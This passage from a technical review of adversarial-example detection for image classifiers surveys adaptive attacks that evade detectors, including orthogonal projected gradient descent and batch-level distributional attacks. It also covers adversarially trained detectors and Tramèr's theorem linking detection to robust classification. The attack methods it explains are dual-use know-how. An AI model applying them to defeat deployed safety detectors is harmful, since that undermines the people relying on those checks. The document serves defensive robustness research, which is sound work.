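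Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class, so that a picture of a cat, for example, produced the same logits as an ordinary picture of a dog. This reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17% at ε = 8/255, and to zero when they also averaged over the noise.

**Turning a Weakness into a Strength**, by Hu and others, relies on two properties of clean images. Random noise rarely changes their predicted label, but a gradient attack changes it quickly because a class boundary is close. The detector accepts only images with both properties. Its designers tested it with an attack whose loss had four weighted terms, two of which had no usable gradient. The successful attack did not use this loss. It first made a high-confidence adversarial image, which passes the noise test but fails the other test because it lies too far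 from the boundary. It then searched along the straight line back to the original for a point that was closer to the boundary but still stable under noise. Accuracy fell below 1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

**Asymmetrical adversarial training**, by Yin and others, uses a separate detector for each class, trained on attacked images from the other classes. If the classifier labels an image "dog", only the dog detector checks it. Yin and others tested the defence with an attack that tried to fool the classifier and every detector at once, which is much harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, fooled only that class's detector, and kept the best result. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. A second version has no classifier and picks the class whose detector responds most strongly. Its accuracy fell from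 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training.

The same happened with a detector for speech recognition, which checks whether the first half of a recording, transcribed alone, matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers tested it with an attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on the change to the sound, a sign of a mistake in the attack. The corrected attack always succeeded, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no detector.

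In all these cases the successful attack was simpler than the one the defence's designers had used. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. They also warned against using old attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Why adding two losses can stall

The usual way to get a wrong label and a low detection score at once is to add the two aims together and minimise

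L(x′) + λ · g(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants, g is the detector's score (it raises an alarm above zero), and λ sets their relative weight.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails. If λ is too large, the search pushes the detection score far below zero while the classifier still gives the correct label. The search has then used its perturbation budget on evading a detector it had already evaded, which the paper calls perturbation waste. If λ is too small, the image gets the wrong label but the detector flags it. The right value can also change during the search, so that no single λ works throughout.

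The search can even stop completely. If the classifier's gradient is (2, 1), the detector's is (−2, −1) and λ is 1, the two add up to zero and the image stops changing, whether or not it fools the classifier or the detector.

Their first remedy, selective projected gradient descent, follows one gradient at each step instead of adding the losses. It follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not yet give the wrong label the attacker wants, and the detector's otherwise. This avoids wasting steps on a classifier that is already fooled, but a step that helps with one aim may undo progress on the other, and the image can alternate between fooling only the classifier and only the detector.

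Orthogonal projected gradient descent also works on one aim at a time, but first removes the part of the gradient that would affect the other. If a is the classifier's gradient and b the detector's, the attack uses

a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) · b.

If a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1), then a · b = −2 + 1 = −1 and b · b = 2, so the shared part is −½ × (−1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting this from a leaves (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the detector's gradient, b, because −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. A step in that direction therefore leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order.

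The attack moves against the gradient to reduce the loss. A step of −0.1 × (2, 1) would lower the classifier's loss by about 0.5 but raise the detection score by about 0.1. A step of −0.1 × (1.5, 1.5) lowers the loss by about 0.45 and leaves the detection score unchanged. The second step makes a tenth less progress, but the attacker does not have to undo a rise in the detection score afterwards. This method would also have no useful step if the two gradients were exactly opposite, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to change, so some useful direction nearly always remains.

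The paper's formula appears to have the projection the wrong way round. Read in the usual way, it turns (2, 1) into (2.4, 1.2), a longer step in the same direction, but according to the accompanying text the step should be at right angles to the other gradient.

### Four detectors defeated

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- **The honeypot defence** plants small patterns in the training images so that the network learns an easy shortcut to each label. An attacker's search should find these shortcuts, and the detector flags images whose activations resemble those of the planted patterns.
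- **Dense Layer Analysis (DLA)** trains a second classifier on activations from the protected network's fully connected layers.
- **The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID)** compares the classifier's output with that of a second network that transforms the image first. The two should disagree more about adversarial examples.
- **The SPAM detector** borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, and looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

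The table shows the share of targeted attacks that produced the chosen label and got past the detector. It gives the higher result from the two new methods in each case, except for SPAM, where the researchers ran only the orthogonal method.

| Detector | Dataset | Designers' tests, ε = 0.01 | New attacks, ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | New attacks, ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | New attacks, ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
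|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

Even a defender willing to reject half of all clean images would have stopped only a minority of the attacks at the larger budget. The CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes on a single GPU.

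The evidence is strongest for the first three detectors, because the attackers used the designers' own code and trained models. The honeypot and DLA designers also confirmed that the images evaded their detectors. For SPAM, the attackers rewrote the code and replaced the original set of simple classifiers with a small neural network. Their attack on this version shows that the pixel statistics are a poor basis for detection, but they did not test the exact published detector.

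The orthogonal method sometimes did worse than the selective method. Against DLA at ε = 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective method. Someone who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overestimated DLA's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from applying their attack blindly.

### Attacks on statistical detectors

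After Gao and colleagues repaired the maximum mean discrepancy test, which judges a whole batch of inputs, they also attacked it themselves and considered it secure. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, broke it by making the discrepancy part of the attack. Their attack alters a batch of images together and minimises

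γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(G, X′) + Σⱼ L(x′ⱼ, tⱼ).

X′ is the attacked batch, and G is a guide set of clean images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target labels. MMDᵢ is the discrepancy between X′ and G at layer i of the network. The second sum is the usual loss for classifying each image as its target label tⱼ, and γ sets the balance between the two sums.

The first attack matched only the layer that the repaired test examines, the last one before the logits. The test then detected only 1% of batches of 100 attacked images, though it had detected every batch of 30 ordinary PGD images. Similar tests on earlier layers still detected 80% to 100% of the attacked batches. Attacking the fifth layer instead hid the images from a test on that layer, but a test on the fourteenth detected every batch.

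Matching all the layers at once solved this. On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03, 97% of the images got their target label, and no layer's test detected more than 3% of batches of 100. A higher γ made the attack harder to detect but less successful. At γ = 1, every image got its target label, but the repaired test detected 20% of batches of 300. At γ = 128, it detected only 0.3%, but 58% of the images got their target label. The main results use γ = 32.

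The same images also got past detectors that examine one input at a time. To catch 95% of attacks, the kernel density detector had to flag 40% of clean images when the attack was PGD and 95% when it was the new attack, which is no better than guessing. For The Odds Are Odd, the figure rose from 56% to 88%, although Kaya and colleagues did not adapt the attack to it. They wanted a standard adaptive attack that works on many detectors, which is in tension with the advice to design each attack by hand. It seems worth running as a first test, because a detector that fails it needs no further study, though one that passes may still fail against a more specific attack.

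The attack has two weaknesses. With 2,000 attacked images, half of them for tuning, the repaired test again detected 78% of batches. The attack is also much easier to detect if the attacker lacks the model's parameters. When it was transferred between two separately trained networks of the same design, only 46% of the images got their target label, and the best layer's test detected 84% of batches of 100.

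Zhou and colleagues tested their newer batch detector with an attack modelled partly on this one. The attack maximises the classifier's loss and minimises the detector's statistic, with full knowledge of both. At ε = 4/255, their measure of feature spread alone detected every ordinary PGD batch of 10, but only 18.6% of the adaptive ones. The detection rate of their noise-response measure fell from 48.6% to 38.8%. Together, the two measures detected 81.8% of adaptive batches of 10 and all batches of 30.

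The combined test did surprisingly better than either of its parts. An attacker may be unable to lower both measures at once, or the combined statistic may just be harder to optimise, in which case a better attack would evade the test more often. These batches also contained only attacked images. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the combined test detected only 35% of batches, even though the attack was ordinary PGD.

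### Training the detector on attacks against it

Adversarial training made classifiers more robust, so several researchers have applied it to detectors. The defender attacks the classifier and the detector together, adds the resulting images to the detector's training data, and repeats. Metzen and colleagues did this in 2017 with very small perturbations, and asymmetrical adversarial training is a version of it.

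Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained a detector against orthogonal projected gradient descent, a method they call RADAR. The detector is a second image network with two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". The classifier is unchanged, so it loses accuracy only on clean images that the detector wrongly rejects. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes from ImageNet, with an attack budget of ε = 16/255.

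Before this training, the detectors separated ordinary PGD images from clean ones perfectly. Against the orthogonal attack, their average AUC was 13% on CIFAR-10 and about zero on the other two datasets, so the detectors usually rated attacked images as more benign than clean ones. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the others. After training, the average AUC was 98% or more on every dataset, and the attack almost never succeeded.

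These results are probably too good. Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% at other budgets. The best possible attack cannot become less successful with a larger budget, because an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 16/255 may also choose a smaller change. The attack therefore missed adversarial examples that existed. Each of its steps was also nearly half the size of the whole budget, which made the search coarse.

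The researchers also saw the attack's loss level off at a high value after training and took this as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern. They tested the detectors only with PGD and the two methods from 2021, one of which they had used for training. Nobody else appears to have published a re-test.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) reports much more modest results. It is by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who also wrote the paper on moving detectors between networks. Their detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first. The detection score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to the first classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier answers "dog", the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.1, and the threshold for dogs is 0.6. The score is 0.9, so the system rejects the image. If an attack raises the verifier's probability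 to 0.5, the score falls to 0.5 and the system accepts the image.

To train the verifier, they look for altered images that minimise

J_c(x′, r) − J_v(x′, y) + 0.05 · G(x′, r).

J_c is the classifier's loss for a wrong target label r, and J_v is the verifier's loss for the true label y. Lowering the total pushes the classifier towards r and the verifier away from y. G is a penalty based on activation signatures. For each class, the researchers choose up to 256 activations that best distinguish real members of the class from attacks imitating it, and record their typical values. The penalty grows as the image's activations move away from the values for class r, so the training images have to resemble real members of that class in their internal activations too. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels. The system uses the signatures only during training.

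The researchers attacked the finished detector with full knowledge of both networks. The table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also evaded the detector, when the detector's false positive rate was about 5%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes), same budget | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
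| AutoAttack, then PGD against the detector, same budget | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner style, L2, ε = 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

More than half of the attacks got through in nearly every case, but the older methods did far worse in the same tests. Detectors based on confidence, Mahalanobis distance or activations let through at least 97% of the L∞ attacks aimed at them. The improvement came from training on detector-aware attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, leaving out this training reduced the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0%.

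The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but did not help with detection. The detector let through 57.2% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with them and 51.1% without them.

The poor L2 results partly reflect a larger perturbation budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, well below the 3.0 allowed in the L2 test. STL-10 images are larger, and the same change at their full size of 96 × 96 pixels gives an L2 distance of about 5.2. The L2 budget was therefore tighter than the L∞ budget on STL-10, which probably explains why the detector did better on that dataset.

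The three L∞ attacks gave almost identical results, which may mean they came close to the best possible attack. They may also miss the same weaknesses, since all three optimise the same joint objective with similar gradient steps, and none of them was orthogonal projected gradient descent. The paper dates from November 2026, and there is no sign yet of an independent re-test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far have released their code, so a re-test should be easy to run.

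On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the RADAR paper reports that about 0.2% of attacks succeed, whereas more than half get past the verifier. RADAR was trained on 100-step attacks and the verifier on seven-step attacks, which could explain some of the gap. Given the problems with RADAR's tests, the verifier's figures seem a more realistic guide to what this kind of training achieves.

### Other detectors from 2026

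Full-knowledge tests are still not universal, and their strength varies. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed a detector to transfer between networks. It was trained only on attacks against the classifier, yet did well against detector-aware attacks, though those attacks may have been weak. In their later paper, a simpler activation-based detector had an AUC of only 3.0% on CIFAR-10 when an attack targeted it directly. The designs differ, but this result strengthens the suspicion that the earlier attacks were weak.

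*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) works with CLIP-style models, which measure how well an image matches a written description. The detector compares each image with descriptions in seven broad categories, reduces the responses to 43 numbers, and passes them to a small network. The paper tests detector-aware attacks, although its stated threat model covers only attacks on the classification scores.

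*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports the highest detection rate among these recent papers, but does not test attacks on the detector itself. Its detector averages the scores of three small networks and raises an alarm only if a separate linear classifier agrees. Wan and Yang report that it caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks on a CLIP classifier at ε = 3/255, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 clean images. The strongest earlier method they tested caught 95.56%, with 89 false alarms.

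All five of their attacks, including AutoAttack, tried to fool only the CLIP classifier, not the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could compute gradients through every part of it. The detector raises an alarm only when both the average score and the linear classifier flag an input. This keeps false alarms low, but it also means the attacker would have to evade only one of them.

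## Whether detection is easier than robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier it can be to reject an adversarial input than to classify it correctly, while research on detectors mostly assumes that rejecting it is much easier.

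Tramèr begins with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and one that can also reject inputs and reaches 90% at ε = 8/255. Researchers would doubt the first claim at once, because the best classifier trained without extra data then reached about 79% at that budget. The second claim is harder to judge because detectors had no long-standing record to compare it with. Tramèr's theorem implies that the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time.

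### Three kinds of error

Let x be a clean input with correct label y, f(x) the model's output, and x̂ an altered version of x.

- **Risk** is the share of clean inputs for which f(x) ≠ y.
- **Robust risk** at ε is the share of clean inputs for which f(x̂) ≠ y for at least one x̂ within distance ε of x. The unaltered input counts as one of these.
- **Robust risk with detection** at ε is the share of clean inputs for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which the model accepts some x̂ within distance ε and gives it a label other than y.

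In the third definition, robust risk with detection, rejecting a clean input is an error but rejecting an altered one is not. A model that rejects every input therefore has a robust risk with detection of 100%. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust risk, and robust accuracy with detection is 100% minus robust risk with detection.

For example, suppose a model with a detector mislabels 40 of 1,000 clean images and rejects another 50, for a risk of 9%. Among the 910 images it gets right, an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 200 and can at most trigger a rejection for another 150. The robust risk with detection is (90 + 200)/1,000 = 29%, so the robust accuracy with detection is 71%. If rejecting altered images also counted as an error, the accuracy would be 56%.

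### A classifier built from a detector

Tramèr's main theorem starts from a detector with risk α and, at distance ε, robust risk with detection β. From it he builds a classifier with risk at most α and, at distance ε/2, robust risk at most β. The classifier works as follows:

1. Give the input x̂ to the detector. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
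3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

The proof considers any clean input x on which the detector is robust at distance ε. This means the detector labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. The attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will still find an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may return a different accepted input, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector accepts x′, so its label for x′ must be correct too. The classifier therefore labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly. This holds for every clean input on which the detector is robust, which gives the bound on robust risk. The bound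 on ordinary risk follows because the classifier returns the detector's label whenever the detector accepts a clean input.

A one-pixel image shows why the distance halves. Suppose the clean pixel value is 100 and ε is 8. The detector labels values from 98 to 102 "cat", labels values of 110 or more "dog", and rejects everything else, so it is robust at distance 8. The search checks values within 4 of its input. If the attacker changes the pixel to 104, the search covers 100 to 108 and finds only values labelled "cat". After a change to 107, it covers 103 to 111 and finds only values labelled "dog". A wider search from 107 would find both labels.

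The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111 and noise flips some of the digits. The receiver can always detect up to four flips, because it takes five to turn one message into the other. The receiver can also correct up to two flips by choosing the nearer message. If 01001 arrives, for example, 00000 is two flips away and 11111 is three. If there could have been as many as four flips, the receiver can tell that 01001 is damaged but not which message was sent. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages. The classifier has no list of clean images, so it uses the detector to identify inputs it can treat as valid.

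The construction changes only how the system uses a trained detector, so the classifier needs no extra training data. Limits that apply to every robust classifier, however slow, therefore also apply to detectors. For example, Tsipras and others describe artificial tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have poor robust accuracy at some distance ε. The same trade-off must hold for detectors at distance 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, but that appears to be a slip, since a detector robust at ε/2 yields a classifier robust only at ε/4.

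### A detector built from a classifier

Tramèr also proved a converse. From a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2, he builds a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one.

If the classifier is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x, it gives every point within ε/2 of x the correct label y, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x̂ that the classifier mislabels, the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it y. The detector's search around x̂ will find this point, or another whose label differs from that of x̂, and the detector will reject x̂.

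Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof requires a halfway point. One always exists under L2 and L∞, but not under L0 if the attacker changes an odd number of pixels.

The converse construction lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image only if no point within ε/2 has a different label, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Searching for such a point is also slow in general. A faster version uses a certified classifier, which can prove that its output is constant within some distance. The detector accepts an input when the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise. Since the proof can fail even when the label is constant, this version may reject more clean images.

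### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr used the first theorem to check fourteen published detectors. For each, he compared the claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε with the best robust accuracy then known for a classifier at ε/2. If the claimed accuracy was much higher, the designers had either made an unannounced breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr usually estimated it with the bound

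robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + risk,

where the false negative rate is the share of attacks the detector misses. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and others, the classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. The sum is 5% + 19% + 20% = 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. By the theorem, a slow classifier would then have at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

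The bound may understate the critics' case against the designers because it can count the same image twice. A clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector wrongly flags adds to both the risk and the false positive rate. The designers' true claims may therefore be stronger, and the gaps wider.

Nine of the fourteen detectors appeared in earlier sections. The other five are by Raghuram and others; Miller and others; Ma and Liu; Li, Bradshaw and Sharma; and Jha and others. Two detectors appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets.

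| Dataset | Detector | Detector's budget, ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2, as of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | LID (Ma and colleagues) | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and others | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Asymmetrical adversarial training (Yin and others) | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
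| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and others | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and others | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | The Odds Are Odd (Roth and others) | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
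| ImageNet | Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and others | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Turning a Weakness into a Strength | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For twelve of the fourteen detectors, the claimed robustness implies a classifier more robust than any then known. Miller's claim of 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the record was 30%. Tramèr calls all twelve gaps large, which is too strong, because Turning a Weakness into a Strength exceeds the record by two points and Grosse's detector exceeds it by four. Gaps of that size might reflect only small differences between models or attacks.

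Raghuram's MNIST claim fails for a simpler reason. Its budget, 8.9, is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real, clean 8 and stay within the budget. No detector can be robust on both digits, because being robust on the 3 means rejecting the 8 or labelling it a 3, which is wrong for a clean 8.

Attacks already described have got past seven of the twelve, including the detectors of Grosse, Feinman, and Hendrycks and Gimpel, so the check seems broadly right. But it works only as a warning, and a detector that passes may still be weak. *The Odds Are Odd* passed because it claimed 66%, below the 79% that classifiers could reach, yet Tramèr and others cut its accuracy to zero in 2020. *Are Odds Really Odd?* had bypassed it in 2019 with a similar attack, and also describes a modified classifier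 that raised the detection rate for this attack to 62.7% at a false positive rate of 5%.

### The best classifiers now

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made his comparison. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The leading results on their standard benchmarks are:

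| Benchmark | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Mądry's 2017 method scores 44.04% on the first benchmark. The current leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models for that benchmark, none newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

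The second-placed model shows why the stronger attacks matter. It adds an operation to the leader's network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a record. According to RobustBench, an attack that accounts for the added operation lowers the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

None of the leaderboard's budgets is half of one in Tramèr's table for the same dataset and distance. But a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, and cannot exceed its accuracy on clean images, so some comparisons are possible. The Mahalanobis detector's claim implies 81% at 10/255, and that of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma implies 80% at 13/255. No listed model reaches either figure even at 8/255. Asymmetrical adversarial training implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, but the record is 84.97% even at the smaller budget of 0.5. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 claim implies 96%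 at 2/255, which is higher than the clean accuracy of every model on the L∞ list. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% at 5/255, while the record at 4/255 is 59.68%. This comparison is rough because they used Tiny ImageNet. The leaderboard does not settle the remaining claims. For example, Miller's 75% at 1.45 is below the record at 0.5, but 0.5 is a much easier budget.

RADAR, a newer detector by Lapid and colleagues, does allow an exact match. It stopped nearly every attack on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. Even if its classifier mislabels 10% of clean images, the bound gives about 85% robust accuracy with detection. That implies a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than 11 points above the record. The attacks used to test RADAR already looked too weak for other reasons, and this gap makes its results even harder to believe. More than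 half of successful attacks at 8/255 evade Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, so its results don't imply an unusually robust classifier.

There may also be a limit to the robust accuracy that anyone can plausibly claim. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the model that currently leads on CIFAR-10, measured how robust accuracy grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They predict that it will level off at about 90% for perturbations of up to 8/255. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

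People also misclassify some of these images. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the leading model. Assuming that they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels, because the attack had made them ambiguous or turned them into recognisable objects of another class. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

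The estimate comes from a small sample of three people from one laboratory. If it is roughly right, a detector that achieves well over 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 would imply that a classifier can outperform people at 8/255.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the implied classifier is useless in practice. Whenever the detector rejects an input, the classifier must search thousands of dimensions for an input the detector accepts, and for a deep network no efficient method is guaranteed to find one. Perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, in which case the implied "breakthroughs" are unremarkable.

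Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether more computation would make classifiers more robust, but argues that the limit seems to be data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. Schmidt and others proved for one artificial task that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. The classifier implied by a robust detector also gets unlimited computation only after training, so it should be less powerful than a model that has it during training too.

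The leaderboard cannot settle the question because its records cover only fast classifiers. Croce and colleagues exclude models that run an optimisation loop on each input, since such loops often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. The implied classifier would need such a loop, so it would be ineligible.

A more recent result gives the objection some theoretical support. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares two kinds of defender. One publishes a fixed model, which the attacker can study before choosing inputs. The other also publishes a model but computes further after the inputs arrive. The paper constructs generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers. On these tasks the second defender succeeds, and no defender of the first kind can with the same training budget.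 The extra computation is only about the square root of the training computation, apart from a factor that depends on the size of the task.

The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and on tasks constructed solely for it. It shows that computation after training can help, but gives no reason to think that it helps much with photographs. For classification, Gluch and colleagues proved that when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power, every learnable task has either a defence that withstands all the weaker attackers or a single attack that beats all the weaker defenders.

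Computational limits on classifiers also do not carry over to detectors. For some artificial tasks, a robust classifier can be learned, but only with an impractical amount of computation. A fast robust detector for such a task would not contradict this, because under Tramèr's theorem it could be converted only into a slow classifier. Tramèr doubts that classifying natural images is such a task, since human vision does it quickly and robustly.

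Designers could also object that they never claimed robustness to every attack. Many of the fourteen papers tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. If a paper claims only that its detector catches FGSM and a few other known attacks, the theorem does not contradict it. But that claim gives little assurance against an attacker who can choose a different method. The objection also does not apply to Raghuram's detector, because its designers tested an adaptive attack and their results still implied a classifier far more robust than the best on record.

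The proof does not apply to adversarial patches, where the attacker replaces one region of an image with any pattern. The usual measure of a patch is the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which does not obey the triangle inequality. If the attacker changes a patch in one corner and the search then changes a patch in another, a single patch of twice the size may not cover both changes. The search may therefore reach an image to which the detector's guarantee does not apply.

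### Certified detectors

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks, because their robust accuracy comes with a proof. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and others with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and others:

| Detector's budget, ε | Certified accuracy with detection at ε | Certified classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

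By the converse theorem, the classifier's 39% at 4/255 implies that a slow detector exists with 39% at 8/255. The actual detector is efficient and comes within two points of that figure. At the larger budget, the gap is one point.

This fits the idea that detection lets a defence handle about twice the perturbation budget, but the evidence is only two comparisons between one pair of defences. The theorem is also less informative here, as Tramèr notes, because computation clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every possible altered image. Provable robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists the certified classifier at 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255, but it correctly labels only 44.73% of clean images.

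### What the option to reject is worth

If a classifier can withstand changes up to 4/255, adding a detector might extend its protection to 8/255 at the same robust accuracy. That is a real gain, but it assumes that rejecting an altered image does no harm. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in. They found that CCAT, an earlier defence, had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% on MNIST at an L∞ distance of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less.

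They therefore require the model to classify small changes correctly, up to some fraction α of the budget, and allow it to reject only larger ones. Their detector rejects any input within a distance δε of the boundary between classes. It can fail on a clean image in two ways:

- It rejects a change of at most αε. The altered image is then within δε of the boundary, so the clean image is within (α + δ)ε.
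- It accepts a wrong label after a change of at most ε. The altered image is then more than δε beyond the boundary, so the clean image is within (1 − δ)ε.

The classifier therefore has to be robust up to the larger of these two distances. The best choice of δ makes them equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. With α = 0, this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. With α = 0.5, where the model must correctly classify changes up to half the budget, the classifier must be robust up to 0.75ε, so detection extends its protection by only a third. With α = 1, detection adds no protection. Chen and colleagues proved this for tasks with two classes, and showed that for some data no detector can do better.

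They also built a practical version, which runs ten steps of PGD from each input and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 they set the search radius to 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, so that the detector rejected about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. Under their own adaptive attacks, its best robust accuracy with detection was 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255. Rejecting inputs on which the same kind of classifier had low confidence gave 50% and 15%. The result at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% already achieved in 2022, so it passes Tramèr's check.

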